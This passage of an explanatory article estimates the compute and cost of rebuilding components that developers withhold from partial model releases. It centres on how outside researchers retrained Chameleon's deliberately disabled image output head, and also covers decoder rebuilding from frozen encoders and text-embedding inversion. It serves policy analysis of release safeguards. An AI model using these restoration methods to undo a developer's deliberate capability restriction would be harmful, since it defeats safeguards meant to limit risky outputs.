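# The cost of rebuilding withheld model components from openly released parts

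## What a partial release leaves out and how rebuilding is priced

In a partial release, a developer publishes some of an AI model's weights (the numbers set during training) but withholds one component, modality, size or variant. The developer may want outside researchers to study the model but consider one of its abilities too risky or too valuable to release. Other people can then try to rebuild the missing piece from the published ones. How much the withholding achieves depends largely on the cost of rebuilding.

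On June 18, 2024, Meta (2024) announced a partial release of Chameleon, a family of models from its research group that can take in and produce any mix of text and images. Meta published "key components" of two sizes, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (weights). These versions accept text and images but return only text. "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model," the company wrote, just after acknowledging that "risks remain". It did not name the risks. It also put the models under a research-only licence, which restrains only people who intend to obey it, whereas withholding image output stops anyone who can't rebuild it.

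### One request, part by part

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a living room to a complete multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data. The user asks it to paint the walls green, show the result and list the colours.

Software first cuts the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The photograph goes through an encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, describes a common design in which the encoder divides the picture into square patches and produces one vector, or "visual token", for each. With patches 16 pixels on a side, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 visual tokens.

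A projector, usually a small network, maps the encoder's image vectors into the input space of the backbone, the large pretrained network that does most of the processing. In most such models the backbone is a language model. (Some designs have no such projector and instead add layers inside the backbone that use the image vectors directly; Vo groups both approaches under "fusion".) The output head, the backbone's last layer, then turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A lookup table turns text tokens back into letters, but image tokens need a decoder to turn them into pixels.

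Real models merge or skip some of these steps. Chameleon turns both images and words into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it has no separate projector, and a single output head scores both kinds of token.

The user of the living-room model loses something different with each missing part. Without the encoder, the model can't take in the photograph, though it will still answer typed questions about paint. A speech model released without its encoder for voice samples may be able to talk only in the voices its developer supplied. Without the projector, both large networks still work, but the answers about the photograph are nonsense because the vectors reach the backbone in the wrong format or don't fit its input.

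If the output head can no longer score image tokens, the backbone may well still compute everything that an image of a green living room requires, but the model produces no image tokens and the user gets only the list of colours. If the head works but the decoder is missing, the user gets a long string of integers that represents a picture and has no way to view it. Without the backbone, the encoder and decoder can perhaps still compress a photograph and reproduce it, but nothing connects the instruction to the image.

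### What the released weights still hold

The cost of replacing a withheld part depends partly on its size, but more on what the remaining parts have already learned in training.

A capability is dormant when the released weights still hold it and only a connection is missing or damaged. Dormant capabilities are the cheapest to restore because the new training only has to produce a working connection. For example, outsiders restored Chameleon's image output by retraining its disabled output head.

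In other releases, the weights contain useful representations but no component that performs the missing function. A language model trained only on text has detailed representations of rooms, walls and colours but has never processed an image. Somebody who wants image input must find or train an encoder, then train a projector on pictures paired with text. Developers extend their own models in a similar way. According to the news report *Llama Herd Expands*, Meta made the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by freezing an existing Llama 3.1 model and adding an image encoder to it. The cost in these cases depends on how large the new part is, how much paired data it needs, and how much of the old model has to run while it trains.

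Rebuilding is expensive when the released weights never held the capability. If a developer publishes a small model and keeps the large one, the small model does not contain the large model's extra skill. The same is largely true of a model whose training data left out a whole subject. A small connecting part cannot supply the missing capability, so the restorer has to add it with new data and a lot of computation, which can cost nearly as much as training a new model.

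These cases can look identical from the outside. Meta described the released Chameleon models as having "text-only output", which would fit any of them. The same announcement said the Chameleon family could output any combination of text and images, and referred to a research paper from the month before. This strongly suggested that the original weights had held image generation, but readers could not tell whether the safety tuning before release had erased it, damaged it or left it alone. The practical way to find out is to freeze the released weights, train a small new part on top and see how fast the quality rises. A developer can run that trial before publishing anything. A quick rise is good evidence of a dormant capability, but a slow one is harder to interpret because a badly designed trial could produce the same result.

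The boundaries are also less sharp than described above. Further training can weaken a capability without removing it, and a model that originally handled images badly will still do so after restoration.

### From training to compute

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over a very large body of data. For a language model the task is to predict the next token. In the notation that Vo uses, the model gives a sequence of tokens the probability

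p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and training raises the probability of the tokens that really did come next. Chameleon's training data came to 4.4 trillion tokens of text, image-text combinations and interleaved sequences of the two, according to RTTNews' *Meta to Launch Chameleon Multi Modal LLM*.

Fine-tuning further trains weights that have already been trained, normally on far less data. Nearly all cheap restoration involves either some form of fine-tuning or training a small new part beside an old model. The person running the training can also freeze parameters, which keeps them in the calculation but stops training from changing them. The parameters that training does change are called trainable.

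For a dense model, one in which every parameter works on every token, a rule of thumb gives the compute for training in full:

compute ≈ 6 × trainable parameters × tokens

The result is a number of arithmetic operations. The 6 has a simple origin. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error takes about four more: two to carry the error signal back through the layers, and two to work out the correction for each parameter. Tokens here means tokens processed, so a second pass over the same data costs as much as the first. One pass of the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon over 4.4 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10²³ operations. (The rule ignores the extra work that very long inputs cause.)

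A frozen backbone breaks the formula, because its parameters drop out of the count while much of their work remains. They need no corrections, which saves two of the six operations. Whether the other backward operations disappear too depends on where the trainable part sits. A projector comes before the backbone, so the error signal has to travel back through the whole backbone to reach it, and each frozen parameter still costs about four operations per token. A new output head comes after the backbone, and there each frozen parameter costs only the two forward operations. So with a frozen backbone:

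compute ≈ (6 × trainable parameters + k × frozen parameters) × tokens

where k is about 4 for a new part in front of the backbone and about 2 for one behind it. In the second arrangement the restorer can even run the backbone over the data once, save its outputs, and train the new head on those for as many passes as it takes.

Freezing parameters also saves memory, which may matter more than the saving in operations to someone with little hardware. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes for each trainable parameter, counting the weight, its gradient and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, but only about 2 bytes for a frozen one. A model of 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes if all of them are trainable and 14 if all are frozen, not counting working memory. A single H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip used in the examples below, usually has 80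 gigabytes.

### From compute to money

The second formula is plain multiplication:

money = GPU-hours × hourly price

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The GPU-hours a training run needs equal its total operations divided by the number one chip sustains per hour. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall well short of that because chips wait for data and for each other, but a well-run job can reasonably be assumed to reach 40 per cent of the rating.

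Fine-tuning all of a dense 7-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹, operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one H100 GPU would need 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours. On October 16, 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud providers stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the run costs about $80.

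Now freeze the 7 billion parameters and train only a projector of 20 million in front of them, on the same tokens. The model has over 99 per cent fewer trainable parameters, and the price falls only by a third, to about $54. Somebody who put the projector's 20 million parameters into the first formula and forgot the backbone would get five minutes of computing and a price of 23 cents, too low by a factor of more than 200. With the new part behind the backbone instead, the frozen parameters account for about $27. (A projector would normally need far fewer than a billion tokens, which is where most of the real saving comes from.)

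The $2.74 is one of several published H100 prices. EconoTimes also gave a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised H100 rates in the same week, based on 36 listings by 34 providers, but warned against comparing the two figures directly because they rest on different data. Nebius, a specialist provider, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to a customer notice that users reshared online and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a July survey by the vendor IntuitionLabs, gives the widest range, from $1.38 at the cheapest marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies for functionally the same chip. At those prices, the $80 run could cost anywhere from about $40 to $360.

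S&P Global Energy, which has launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chip models, attributes such price differences to the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract. Providers usually sell interruptible service at a discount because they may take the capacity back at short notice. A fine-tuning job that saves its progress every few minutes can tolerate such interruptions, so the low end of the price range is often the relevant one for restoration.

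GPU rental prices also change, and in 2026 they have mostly risen. H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and those of the newer H200 160 per cent, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Rent for the still newer B300 rose from $4.55 per GPU-hour in autumn 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then soon fell to $7.19 as American export rules left Asian data centres with capacity to sell, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The cost of the same restoration by the same method can therefore change noticeably within a year. GPU-hours on a named chip are a steadier measure, but they also leave out data, skilled labour and failed attempts, which need their own rules.

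Even at the highest GPU prices on the market, restoring a dormant capability costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. Meta's researchers used more than 5 million A100 GPU-hours to train the two Chameleon sizes, according to RTTNews. In October 2026, monthly leases of A100 servers in the Yangtze River Delta averaged 6.77 yuan per chip per hour, according to the index in Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 prices in the Yangtze River Delta catch up*. At that rate, the chips alone for the original training would cost about 34 million yuan, or roughly $5 million. That is some 60,000 times the cost of the $80 run, while the highest H100 price is nine times the lowest.

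## Retraining a disabled output head to restore image generation in Chameleon

In July 2024, the month after Meta published Chameleon without image output, a research team in Shanghai released Anole, a version that could generate images. The team had trained about half a per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights for half an hour on eight GPUs. So little training was enough because the disabled part was the output head.

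### How Chameleon writes an image

Chameleon comes with an image tokenizer, a separate network made up of an encoder, a decoder and a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors representing typical pieces of an image. Hugging Face's *Chameleon*, the model's documentation in its software library, lists an input size of 512 by 512 pixels and a codebook of 8,192 vectors, each containing 256 numbers. The encoder reduces the image to a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest codebook entry, turning the image into a sequence of 1,024 whole numbers. To turn such a sequence back into an image, the decoder looks up each number in the codebook and converts the matching vectors into pixels.

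A choice among 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the whole picture fits into about 1.7 kilobytes, against 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. This compression loses fine detail. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose later project *Lumina-mGPT* started from the same released weights, point out that the tokenizer limits image quality however good the rest of the model is.

The codebook numbers take up about an eighth of the backbone's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and text takes up most of the rest. The model generates an image by predicting 1,024 image tokens one at a time, row by row from top to bottom. Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, a study by Meta researchers, that Chameleon runs twice for every image token, once with the prompt and once without it, and gives more weight to the tokens that the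 prompt makes more likely. They measured a generation time of about 160 seconds per image on an A100.

The output head is a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 is also the length of the state vector h that leaves the backbone's final layer. The score of token i is the product of its row wᵢ with that vector, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

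sᵢ = wᵢ · h

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head only multiplies and adds, so the information that distinguishes a patch of green wall from a patch of sofa must already be in the hidden state h. The 32 layers before the head learned to put it there during pretraining, when Chameleon was trained to predict the next token in sequences full of images. Scrambling the image rows of the head makes the scores for image tokens useless but does not change h.

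According to its documentation, Chameleon keeps separate tables for input and output, so a developer can damage the image rows of the output head without affecting image input. In a model that shares one table for both, the same damage would also leave the model unable to take in images.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

*Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a follow-up by Hu, Ma and colleagues, most of whom also wrote the Anole paper, explains the team's reasoning. It appeared in the 2025 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The released Chameleon could describe photographs well, so its layers were evidently receiving image tokens and processing them properly. The fault was therefore most likely in the output head. The team plotted the head's values and found that the rows for text tokens looked ordinary, but the rows for tokens 4 to 8,197 looked abnormal,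 in the ICLR post's words "as if noise has been added". That block has 8,194 rows, two more than the codebook, presumably because it includes the markers that open and close an image. The obvious explanation is that Meta deliberately overwrote these rows, though the pattern alone doesn't prove it.

Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, froze the rest of the model and trained only those rows, on 5,859 pictures from LAION-5B art, a public collection of images from the web. For each position in a picture, the frozen backbone produces h, the head scores the possible next tokens, and training compares the result with the token that really came next. It then shifts each image row a little:

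change in wᵢ ∝ (yᵢ − pᵢ) × h

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Training moves the correct token's row towards the current state vector and all other rows away from it. Among these other rows, those whose tokens had the highest probability move furthest.

With h fixed, training the output head is logistic regression with many categories. The loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) has a single valley, so training can't get stuck in a bad solution, and a modest amount of data brings it close to the best one. The team's loss levelled off after three passes over the pictures.

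The disabled block of the output head has 8,194 × 4,096 parameters, or 33.6 million, which is consistent with the paper's "less than 40M". The 5,859 images, at 1,024 tokens each, total 6.0 million tokens, which matches the "approximately 6 million" on Chern and colleagues' project page. Running eight A100s for half an hour uses 4 GPU-hours, which costs about $4 at October 2026 rental prices.

Even this was more than the job needed. By the formula for a new part behind a frozen backbone, three passes take (6 × 33.6 million + 2 × 7 billion) × 18 million operations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. One A100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would finish in about 35 minutes. If the half hour on eight chips covered all three passes, the team used around seven times the minimum, which is unremarkable for a research group's first attempt. Saving the backbone's outputs after a single pass would cut the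 work further but require about 49 gigabytes of storage. The frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes and the trainable rows well under one, so the whole job should fit on a single gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Meta used more than 5 million A100 GPU-hours to train both model sizes. Dividing these in proportion to parameter count gives roughly 850,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A calculation from the number of training tokens supports that estimate. Lee and colleagues put the training at around 10 trillion tokens, more than twice the 4.4 trillion in the dataset, which suggests about two passes over it. At six operations per parameter per token, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 4.2 × 10²³ operations. To complete them in 850,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have run at about 44 per cent of their rated speed, which is plausible for a well-run job. On this estimate, the repair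 took about 1/200,000 of the GPU-hours used to train the model.

Image tokens are unusually easy to cover, even with only six thousand pictures for 8,194 rows. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona et al., 2024) studied several image tokenizers, including Chameleon's, and found that pictures use single tokens far more evenly than texts use words. Nearly the whole vocabulary appeared within the first 100 images of one test collection. Anole's training set gave each row around 700 correct examples on average, whereas a text of the same length would have given most rare words hardly any.

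Another team has repeated the repair, which matters because every other experiment on head-only training described here comes from the Anole group. According to Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, the documentation of an open-source training toolkit, its developers trained the head of the original 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on about 4,600 images from laion-art and obtained a model that generates images. The image count is somewhat uncertain because a later passage in the documentation refers to the full dataset.

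The Align-Anything developers then trained their model further on examples that mix text and images in both the request and the answer. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the new model with Anole on 500 such tasks. The new model won 240, lost 175 and tied 85. That margin is too large to be due to chance, but it mostly reflects the extra training, which Anole never had. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether 4,600 images restore the head as well as 5,859 do.

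### Evidence that the capability was dormant

The team's best evidence that the released weights already held the ability to draw comes from a version of the same training with far less data. In the ICLR post, they went back to the original Chameleon and trained its head on four pictures of human faces until the loss stopped falling. The resulting model could generate camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. This makes it less likely that the 6 million tokens of pictures in the larger run had taught the model to draw, badly, from a favourable starting point.

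Four portraits contain no information about camels, so the prompt can produce a camel only if the frozen layers already turn the word "camel" into states that lead, token by token, to a camel's shape. The training only had to connect those states to the right codebook numbers.

The arithmetic makes the result stranger than it first looks. Four pictures contain 4,096 image tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 codebook entries never appeared as a correct answer, and training never pulled their rows towards anything. One explanation is that the entries found in four faces are enough to compose most other things, since a patch of brown with a soft edge can belong to a cheek or to a camel. Another is that the damaged rows still held part of their original values under the noise, in which case training only had to clean them up. The published results don't settle which is right. Either way the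 drawing ability came from the backbone, though on the second explanation the head itself was only partly disabled, and a developer who replaced the rows with pure noise might force a restorer to use more pictures. (Probably not many more, given how quickly image tokens cover the codebook.)

The team published samples from the four-face model but no success rate, so readers can't tell how often a request for a camel produced an image of one.

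The team also repaired the head of the larger Chameleon, which Meta calls the 34-billion model and most outside researchers call the 30B. With the same training settings as the 7-billion version, it produced richer pictures that included more of what the prompts asked for, such as a sunset or rising smoke that the smaller model had left out. The 30B also did about 10 per cent better on GenEval, an automatic benchmark that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many images match short prompts specifying objects, numbers and colours. The team didn't give the two scores behind that percentage. Even so, the improvement suggests that the skill didn't come from the training data, since the same data should otherwise have produced roughly the same pictures in both models.

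### Where training the head stops helping

Training the head on more images soon stopped making much difference, as expected if the backbone supplies the skill. The team added 30,000 high-quality images and saw no noticeable improvement. A night-time city street still lacked the requested pedestrians. They then added another 100,000 images from JourneyDB, a dataset made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Faces gained some detail and waterfalls a better shape, but a figure that should have been holding a guitar was not. The model did not improve significantly even on prompts from the new training set.

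This is how a linear readout should behave. Once its rows are close to the loss's only minimum, more data moves them only slightly. If h doesn't represent a guitar in somebody's hands, no choice of rows can add one to the image. Too little training does cause a separate visible fault, a horizontal break across the picture. In one case, the team's undertrained model drew two similar dinosaurs, one above the break and one below. The team suspects this happens because the model generates images row by row.

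Going beyond the ceiling of head-only training requires changing the backbone, which is harder. Training all the parameters on the original 6,000 images with the same settings produced only stripes. Meaningless error signals from the scrambled head probably damaged the working backbone layers before the head could recover. Head-only training avoids this because it does not update the backbone.

Starting from the repaired Anole instead of the original didn't solve the problem either. In one full fine-tuning run, the loss fell to 0.005, compared with about 5 for head-only training, but the generated pictures were chaotic. A loss of 5 is equivalent to an even choice among about 150 tokens, which is plausible for natural images because many different patches could reasonably come next. A loss of 0.005 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 99.5 per cent, almost certainly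 because it had memorised its training pictures.

The team instead suspected that the standard loss is ill-suited to images because it scores each token separately. They added a second term that compares the whole generated picture with the original in the codebook's vector space. In a test with 2,000 training images, the new term prevented the collapse at a weight of 0.5 but made the pictures too smooth at higher weights. It may well help when data is scarce, but the results of Liu and colleagues make it hard to blame the standard loss in general. They also trained all of Chameleon's parameters, and next-token prediction worked with 10 million image-text pairs.

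To get better pictures, they trained the model in three stages, at resolutions of about 512, 768 and 1,024 pixels on a side, so that it could learn composition on short sequences, which take less compute, and fine detail on long ones. They added tokens for the picture's height and width and for the end of each row, because the same 1,024 patches could otherwise represent a square or a long strip. They also mixed in ordinary text and image-description data to keep the model from losing its other skills. When the Anole team tuned Anole on text alone, it could no longer handle anything but text.

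Liu and colleagues also underestimated a small correction called z-loss at first, because papers on such models rarely mention it, and their training diverged without it. The probabilities in the head's formula depend only on differences between scores, so all the scores can drift upwards together without any penalty until training becomes unstable. Z-loss holds the scores down by adding 0.00001 × log² Z to the error, where Z is the sum in the formula's denominator. When the Anole team tried it on 10,000 samples, it made no visible difference. Dealing with such problems is part of the cost of restoration, but a count of GPU-hours for the final run leaves it out.

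Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Lumina-mGPT took seven days on 32 A100s, or 5,376 GPU-hours. That is over 1,300 times Anole's figure but less than 1 per cent of the estimate for pretraining. At the A100 lease price used above, the run would cost a little over $5,000.

| Training run | Part trained | Image data | A100 GPU-hours | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's pretraining, 7B | All parameters | Part of a mixed text and image dataset | About 850,000 (estimate) | 0.39 |
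| Chern and colleagues, 7B | 8,194 rows of the output head | 5,859 images | 4 | None published |
| ICLR post, later run, 7B | All parameters | Not given | Not given | Just over 0.39 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7B | All parameters | 10 million image-text pairs | 5,376 | 0.56 (model size not given) |

The third run in the table matters most for estimating the compute needed for a full restoration, because it is the only one reported to match the withheld original. The Anole team reports a score of over 0.39 after full fine-tuning and calls this comparable to the unreleased 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, but the score is self-reported and they published no GPU-hours for the run. A full restoration therefore takes somewhere between 4 and 5,376 GPU-hours. The smaller run restored image generation of unknown quality, which is enough for someone who only needs recognisable pictures, while the larger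 run produced a model that performed well above the original.

### How good the restored images are

Chern and colleagues evaluated Anole by looking at its output. Their paper presents sample pictures, including a coffee cup beside a croissant and dinosaurs in Times Square, and describes them as high-quality and close to the instructions. It has no benchmark scores and no comparison with the original Chameleon, which the team couldn't run with image output. The team's own later tests on the same model showed failures to follow instructions, including the missing pedestrians and the missing guitar.

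Outside researchers have built on Anole more than they have evaluated it. *UnifiedVisual* (2025), a project on training data, used it as a base model and trained it on 240,000 samples with 64 H100s. Adding image-understanding examples to a fixed set of generation examples raised its GenEval score, so training more of the model can improve generation beyond the limit reached by training the head alone. *UnifiedVisual* also acknowledges that two other open models, Janus-Pro-7B and Emu3-Gen, make more realistic images than the improved Anole. It reports a low average score of 33.4 for the original Anole across several benchmarks, but these measure image understanding rather than generation.

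The original Chameleon was a mediocre image generator. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it scored 0.39 on GenEval, about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released model from 2022, which scored 0.40. Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, scored 0.55. Anyone who wanted to generate images from text in June 2024 could download a better model instead of restoring Chameleon's image output. Chameleon's advantage over these models was that it could generate text and images in one continuous sequence, such as a recipe with an illustration after each step.

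The gap has since widened. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.86 for a model that, like Chameleon, both reads and generates images, and *InternVL-U* (2026) reports 0.85 for another. Developers published these scores for their own models, and GenEval tests simple prompts, so small differences mean little, but a difference of more than 0.4 is meaningful. By 2026, hardly anybody would restore Chameleon for its images, so it matters for what it showed about disabling an output.

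Whoever restores image generation also decides whether to tune it for safety. Hugging Face notes that Meta tuned the released Chameleon for safety, and advises users who get refusals to ask more concrete questions. Chern and colleagues say they did no such work on Anole's image output, and they ask users to be cautious and report worrying behaviour. Some of Meta's tuning may carry over to images through the frozen layers, but the team did not test this.

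Later users don't have to repeat the half hour of training because the repaired weights are still public. In late August 2026, the Hugging Face download page for one version of the model, *Anole 7b v0.1 hf*, showed 2,026 downloads in the previous month.

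## Training new decoders on released encoders and language models

Meta left Chameleon's decoder in the release, so the Anole team only had to reconnect it. When a developer publishes an encoder without a decoder, the encoder still describes images well, but the restorer has to train a decoder from random weights. Generating new images also requires a second new network to produce the vectors that the decoder turns into pixels.

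### The open rebuilding of DALL-E 2

In January 2021, OpenAI began releasing CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In April 2022, the company announced DALL-E 2, an image generator built around a CLIP model, but kept its weights private. In DALL-E 2, a network called the prior turned a caption into a plausible CLIP image vector, and a decoder turned that vector into a picture. The decoder was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. OpenAI's paper described both networks, so outsiders could try to rebuild them using a released CLIP encoder.

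Kakao Brain, a research company owned by the Korean firm Kakao, published a rebuilt version of DALL-E 2 called Karlo in December 2022. It used the largest type of CLIP that OpenAI had released, which was smaller than the one inside DALL-E 2. Kakao Brain trained a prior of about 1 billion parameters and a decoder of about 900 million from scratch on 115 million image-text pairs. OpenAI had used roughly 250 million images for the same parts. Volunteers at LAION, a German non-profit that publishes image datasets, also trained a prior, using open-source code. For Stable unCLIP, released in March 2023, Stability AI fine-tuned its existing Stable Diffusion 2.1 to accept CLIP image vectors instead of training a decoder from scratch.

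Data and model sizes don't give the cost in GPU-hours, and the better-documented budgets come from later work. Stability AI had released the first Stable Diffusion four months before Karlo appeared, so rebuilding DALL-E 2 was not the quickest way to get an open image generator.

Karlo's decoder received a CLIP vector of only 768 numbers for the whole picture. These can specify a subject and a style but not where everything goes, so the decoder had to fill in the rest. Newer methods keep far more of the encoder's output.

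### Reconstructing a picture from a frozen encoder

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder could recover a whole picture from an encoder not trained for that purpose. Many researchers had assumed it couldn't, because such encoders learn what a picture shows and supposedly discard fine detail.

Their main encoder was DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without captions. The team resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the frozen encoder split it into 256 patches and produced 768 numbers for each. They dropped the encoder's summary vectors and rescaled each patch vector to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A new decoder then turned each vector into a block of 16 by 16 pixels, forming a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

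This keeps 196,608 numbers per picture, exactly as many as the pixels themselves have in three colours. The standard autoencoder from Stable Diffusion compresses the same picture to 4,096. (An autoencoder is an encoder and decoder that together reproduce their input.)

Training adjusts only the decoder, to reduce a loss with three parts:

loss = L1 + LPIPS + 0.75 × λ × adversarial loss

L1 is the average absolute difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. Used alone, it produces blurred pictures, because blurring keeps the average error low where the exact texture is uncertain. LPIPS, a perceptual loss, compares the features that a pretrained vision network computes from each picture, so it penalises missing texture even if the average colour is right. The adversarial loss uses a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, while the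 decoder is trained to produce reconstructions that this network classifies as real. The factor λ rescales the adversarial loss so that its effect on the decoder matches that of the other two.

The decoder trained for 16 epochs (passes over the data) on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Training of the second network began after six epochs, and its output was added to the decoder's loss two epochs later, when the reconstructions were already reasonable.

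The usual measure of the result is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It runs two sets of pictures through Inception-v3, an older image classifier, and summarises the features of each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, as if they followed a normal distribution:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

An FID of 0 means that two sets of images have identical statistics, and lower is better. Reconstruction FID compares photographs with their reconstructions, while generation FID compares real photographs with newly generated images.

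The new decoder reached a reconstruction FID of 0.49 with DINOv2, compared with 0.62 for the standard autoencoder. It scored 0.53 with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained, like CLIP, on captioned images, and 0.16 with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches. Even the smallest decoder, which uses about a fourteenth of the standard decoder's computation per picture, scored 0.58.

FID compares sets of images, though, so a decoder can score well while getting individual pictures wrong. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, also measured pixel error. With the last layer of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reconstruction FID was a respectable 0.60, but the signal-to-noise ratio was only 18.9 decibels, which means a typical error of about 11 per cent of the full brightness range. Summing the outputs of the last 23 of the encoder's 24 layers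 lowered FID to 0.18 and the typical error to about 4.5 per cent.

The earlier layers already contained the missing detail, and adding their outputs together requires no extra parameters. *Beyond the Last Layer* (2026) instead trains a module of about 29 million parameters to combine the layers. Both methods need the encoder's weights, or at least its internal outputs, so a developer who offers only the final vectors through an online service gives away less than one who publishes the encoder.

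Text encoders can be even easier to reverse. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model that recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, each from a single vector. The model guesses a text, encodes it, compares the resulting vector with the target, corrects the guess and repeats. It did much worse when limited to a single guess, and the full method also did much worse on longer passages. The high success rate is less surprising given that a vector of 768 16-bit numbers has room for over 12,000 bits, while specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480. The team also recovered patients' names from vectors of clinical notes, so publishing vectors in place of private text offers little protection if outsiders can run the encoder.

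### From reconstruction to generation

A decoder that reconstructs pictures can't produce a new one unless something supplies new vectors. In this family of methods that is a diffusion transformer, a network that learns to remove noise from the encoder's vectors. Training mixes a real picture's vectors x with random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t) × x + t × ε

and asks the network to predict ε − x, the direction from picture to noise. To generate, the model starts at t = 1 with pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards, typically in 50 steps. The decoder then turns the result into pixels.

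Zheng and colleagues first tried an unmodified diffusion transformer on the DINOv2 vectors. These vectors had given better reconstructions than the standard autoencoder's, but the new pictures were much worse, with a generation FID of 23.08 against 7.13. A small version of the transformer failed completely, with an FID of 215.76.

To find out why, the team trained small transformers on a single picture, which any adequate network should be able to memorise. The transformers succeeded only if their width d (the number of values per patch) was at least the length n of the encoder's vectors. Doubling the depth from 12 layers to 24 made almost no difference.

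The reason is geometric. Whatever a network of width d computes, its final linear layer can only produce outputs in a d-dimensional slice of the n-dimensional space. Photographs might fit into such a slice, but random noise fills every dimension, and the network has to predict the noise too. The error in the missing dimensions therefore remains however long training lasts:

loss ≥ λ_{d+1} + … + λ_n

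Here the λs are the variances of ε − x along its principal directions, from largest to smallest. With a single training picture, only the noise varies, so each λ equals 1 and the average loss per dimension is at least (n − d)/n. For a network of width d = 384 and vectors of n = 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.5, and the team measured a loss of 0.52. With vectors of 1,024 dimensions, the bound is 0.625 for the same network and 0.25 for one of width 768, and the team measured 0.65 and 0.27.

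The width condition explains why the small transformer failed but not the 23.08, because the larger one was already 1,152 wide. Its main problem was the noise schedule, which decides how much of the training happens at each noise level. The same proportion of noise hides less of a picture when each patch has 768 numbers, since the network can combine many partly corrupted clues. The team shifted training towards heavier noise:

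t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(m/4,096)

where m is the total count of numbers per picture. For 196,608 numbers α is about 6.9, and a step that used to be half noise becomes 87 per cent noise. This change alone cut the FID from 23.08 to 4.81, already better than the standard autoencoder's 7.13.

The decoder had only been trained on clean vectors, so the team retrained it on noisy ones. This lowered generation FID to 4.28 but made reconstruction slightly worse. They then attached a shallow but very wide module to the transformer, which satisfies the width condition without widening every layer. FID fell to 2.16 after 80 epochs and 1.51 after 800. With guidance, which steers each step away from a weaker model's prediction, it was 1.13.

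Much of this performance comes from the encoder. When the team trained the same two transformers directly on pixels, again with 768 numbers per patch, they scored 51.09 and 30.56 after 80 epochs, compared with 4.28 and 2.16 on the encoder's vectors (lower is better). Starting from a released encoder therefore makes it easier to rebuild the withheld parts, even though the encoder has never produced a picture.

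### Why better reconstruction can give worse pictures

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good generation. MAE had the best reconstruction score of the three encoders but the worst generation score, 16.14 before the decoder's noise training and 8.38 after it. Singh and colleagues found the same conflict when they combined layers. Without guidance, the last layer alone gave their best generation FID, about 1.5, while the 23-layer sum gave 3.01 despite its good reconstruction. With guidance, seven layers gave the best FID, 1.06.

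The common explanation is that detailed vectors are simply harder for a generator to learn. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, put much of the blame on the decoder instead. A generator's vectors are always slightly wrong, and the visible damage depends on how strongly the decoder reacts to an error in each direction. For small errors,

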